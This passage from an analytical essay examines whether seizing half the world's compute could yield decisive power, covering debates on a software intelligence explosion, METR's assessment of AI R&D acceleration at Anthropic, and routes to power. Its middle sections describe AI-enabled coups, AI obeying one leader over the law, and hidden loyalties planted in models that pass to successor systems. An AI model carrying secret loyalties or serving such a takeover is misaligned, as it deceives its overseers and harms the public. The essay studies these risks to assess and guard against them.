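Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute and *L* is research labour, all relative to today. The parameter *ρ* measures how well labour can replace compute. As *ρ* approaches zero, extra labour always helps. If *ρ* is negative and compute stays fixed, the pace has a ceiling of 2^(−1/*ρ*), however many researchers there are and however clever they are.

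| *ρ* | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 times today's | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 2.4 times | 4.9 times | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0 | 3.2 times | 32 times | None |

Epoch AI argued that an intelligence explosion would probably fizzle out. Using −0.4, an estimate for American manufacturing, as an example, it concluded that growth would stop before software became ten times as efficient. In Forethought's reply, Tom Davidson objects that the manufacturing data come from factories where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. He adds that the data don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster.

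Davidson's best argument is that a fixed stock of chips doesn't mean a fixed number of experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Sceptics can answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, and that better algorithms don't allow more of those. But the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's compute, and Davidson points out that algorithmic progress did not slow down.

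Davidson also thinks a ceiling of six is implausibly low for an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers, and puts *ρ* between −0.2 and 0. That is largely a judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers. Forethought's overall estimate is a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

Data from AI companies haven't settled how far labour can replace compute in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimate. Their result depends on a disputed assumption. Labour replaces compute easily in one of their models but hardly at all in another, which assumes that researchers need experiments near the scale of frontier models.

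Henry Josephson reported in a guest post for Epoch AI that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. This would hurt a holder whose stock of chips had stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this counts against such an explosion, but only slightly. Davidson argues that companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time, so growth in scale can't explain much of the progress they see. Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data.

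Organisation might also limit progress. Phil Trammell argues in a report, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises, that millions of AI researchers would still have to divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. This could stall an explosion even with plenty of chips.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence so far on whether AI can speed up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

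METR estimated that Anthropic's AI had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and that it attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling overall progress takes much more than twice the research labour. Progress comes from both growing compute and better algorithms, and compute has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour must have risen by the square of that speed-up, which is four- to ninefold. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to tenfold.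 Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

With ten times the labour, the formula above gives a pace of 2.4 times the old one if *ρ* is −0.4, and 3.2 times if there is no ceiling. METR's estimate is too imprecise to distinguish between these cases, but it counts against a *ρ* near −1, which would cap the pace at about double.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similar conclusion. Davidson considers an explosion moderately more likely in light of the report, but still finds it "very plausible" that progress will level off at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific ones. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

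### From better AI to a decisive advantage

Suppose the loop works, and the holder alone has superintelligent AI. It would still have to make countries with armies do what it wants. A decisive strategic advantage would let it prevail, but Delaney notes that it could still suffer heavy losses in the process. Delaney calls a lead that would let it win with only small losses an overwhelming strategic advantage.

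Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to both. China has roughly 600 warheads, according to public estimates. A surprise attack that destroyed 95 per cent of them would leave about 30, and few governments would risk 30 of their cities. Hacking may not help much, because a state can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks.

Superintelligent AI might eventually design defences against these weapons, or new weapons. But someone would have to manufacture them, and factories take years to build. The holder could use its early lead to interfere with rival AI projects while it built up its industry, which is how Delaney describes the path to a decisive advantage. Its AI would have to stay far ahead until the construction was finished.

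Rivals would have some warning. Seizing half the world's compute is hard to hide, and Delaney doubts that American companies could keep Chinese spies from following their technical progress. But predicting what a new technology will do is harder than learning that someone is developing it. China's leaders might know every detail of an American project and still not believe that it threatened them until it was too late.

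They might also steal the results. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the training methods for an AI system that outperforms the best human researchers, and perhaps its weights as well. A theft could wipe out months of a software lead in days, although the thief would still have fewer chips to run the stolen model.

A holder that only wants to rule its own country doesn't need to disarm anyone. If that country has nuclear weapons, deterrence protects the new rulers from foreign armies too.

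### Taking over a state

Even a dictator needs soldiers to carry out orders, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet army, police and KGB tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. They had tanks in central Moscow, but key units would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

AI could remove this check, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The report considers AI that surpasses top human experts in skills such as planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and describes three dangers:

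- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A government might replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys one person. In one scenario, the military trains its robots to follow both the law and the president, without settling which comes first.
- **Secret loyalty.** A chief executive might have an AI workforce build hidden loyalties into the next generation of models, which then pass them on until a disloyal system reaches the military.
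- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials might keep the best AI for themselves, citing security, and use it to plan a takeover that nobody else could match.

Whoever seized a frontier project would immediately have exclusive access to its AI, and could use that access to gain AI loyal to them. A coup may not need many loyal machines. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. Once in power, the new rulers could replace strikers and even their own supporters with AI. They would also control the country's laws, taxes and power grid, so they could stay in power even if their chips fell behind.

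Such rulers might not keep control of frontier AI. North Korea's government has lasted for more than seventy years with a poor economy and outdated technology. A junta with ageing chips might hold power at home for as long while other countries moved far ahead in AI.

The main difficulty is that armies and ministries would first have to adopt AI on a large scale, which will probably take years, while a coup can be over in days. Courts, journalists and rival AI companies could notice and resist during that time. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, audit models for hidden loyalties and prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards.

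A president would have a head start because they would have legal authority over the army from the first day. AI could help them find weaknesses in the constitution, spy on opponents and produce propaganda, none of which requires robots. This route would be slower than a coup but quicker than waiting for an automated army.

Secret loyalties could outlast the seizure. Suppose insiders controlled a training cluster for a few months, planted a hidden loyalty in the next model and then gave the machines back. If the owner deployed that model widely, the insiders might gain power long after losing the chips. This would work only if nobody noticed the seizure, because an owner who knew about it would presumably throw away every model trained in that time.

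### Making suppliers deliver

A holder could also try to keep its lead by making suppliers deliver chips, and it would need only part of their output. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a holder that starts with half of it can still have 30 per cent after two years by obtaining about a quarter of the new chips.

The American government could put pressure on the chipmaking countries within weeks, since they rely on it for their defence. China would still need Dutch machines and parts after capturing Taiwan's fabs. A faction or an AI system would have to pass for the legitimate customer.

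Threats have to keep working for as long as the holder needs deliveries. A company that gives in today can send the next shipment late or without the engineers who install it. Suppliers would also have time to help the holder's opponents.

Trade might work better than threats. Access to the world's best AI would be worth a great deal to a chipmaker, and the holder could offer it in return for chips. But if downloadable models catch up within ten months, the holder would have to keep improving its own AI to have anything worth offering.

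The holder could instead ask its AI to design a domestic supply chain. The United States might need four or five years to build one. Even if AI halved that time, the first domestic chips would take at least two years to arrive.

### Slowing everyone else down

The holder could also prolong its lead by slowing its rivals' growth. If the holder has five times a rival's compute but gets no more chips, its lead lasts 16 months when the rival's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, 28 months when it doubles each year, and four years when it grows 1.5-fold a year.

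Stopping chip production would therefore do far more for the holder than destroying chips that its rivals would soon replace.

A home government can order domestic competitors to stop training, but foreign rivals are harder to stop. An attack on Taiwan's fabs would damage nearly every advanced economy, and a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose everything might respond with force.

Denial also limits only a rival's hardware. The rival can still steal weights, publish better algorithms or start its own software explosion with the chips it has. The holder would therefore gain time, but would need another way to turn that time into lasting power.

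### What sixteen months would buy

If someone seized half the world's compute on 1 January 2027 and put it all into one project, the largest rival, starting with 10 per cent and growing its compute 3.3-fold a year, would draw level at the end of April 2028.

That fivefold lead equals about a year's growth in the compute used for the largest training runs. Algorithms also improve perhaps three- to tenfold a year, so the lead amounts to only five to seven months of ordinary progress in compute and algorithms combined.

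METR's own measure suggests how small the advantage may be. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people, doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models can complete tasks with checkable answers that take people up to 27 hours. If the trend continued for 16 months, that would rise to almost 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. A rival six months behind would then have AI that could do about five weeks' work. The lead would be useful in hacking or research, but it wouldn't force a great power to surrender.

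The holder therefore needs AI to start improving itself quickly before the rival catches up. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

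In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapts their model so that AI is slower to learn which results matter in the real world, since that is hard to check automatically. This moves the predicted arrival of AI that beats top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. METR's tests of judgement give some support to this caution. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

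*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Extrapolations from METR's trend suggest that AI can reliably do tasks 33 times as long as those it manages at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. Real work is messier than a benchmark, so the gap is a good reason to doubt the earliest dates. It is weaker evidence against the acceleration at Anthropic, because METR estimated that from the company's overall progress.

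The table shows how much of the compute lead would remain at each date. The early dates come from Lifland and colleagues. The late dates come from the slowest of their simple extrapolations and from ronbodkin's model.

| Milestone | Early date | Holder's compute compared with the rival's | Late date | Holder's compute compared with the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can replace human AI researchers | July 2027 | 2.8 times | Mid-2028 | 0.8 times |
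| AI beats top experts at nearly everything | December 2027 | 1.7 times | February 2029 | 0.4 times |

If the loop begins on one of the late dates, the holder has already lost its lead, but on the early dates it still has a chance. Its frozen stock of chips would not hold it back much at first. The forecasts assume that compute grows about 2.8-fold a year, so a project that suddenly gets five times as many chips receives 19 months of that growth on the first day.

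Suppose the loop starts in July 2027, *r* is 1.5 and nothing limits experiments. The holder's software becomes a thousand times as efficient by November. The rival, with its smaller but growing stock, reaches that level in late February. The holder would lead for about three and a half months, and longer if its software was still improving when the rival got there.

That might be enough for people already inside a government to take it over. It looks far too short to build missile defences or a new chip industry, unless the AI could do in weeks what now takes years. The estimate also assumes that the staff cooperated from the first day, that the rival began with equally good software and that nobody stole anything. If the holder needed six months to get the data centres running as one project, the loop could not begin before July, even if the AI was ready.

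A very rough estimate of the probability is 4 to 26 per cent, before allowing for theft, mutiny or war. It comes from multiplying the forecast for AI that beats top experts before 2028 by Forethought's estimate for an explosion on existing hardware. The result may be too low, because an explosion would bring such AI sooner, and Forethought made its estimate before METR's report.

The holder's chances also depend on when it seizes the chips. If it waited until July 2027, it would begin the loop with its full fivefold lead and be more than seven months ahead, instead of three and a half. But by then its rivals' AI would also be able to do research without people, and the rivals would have had six more months to prepare.
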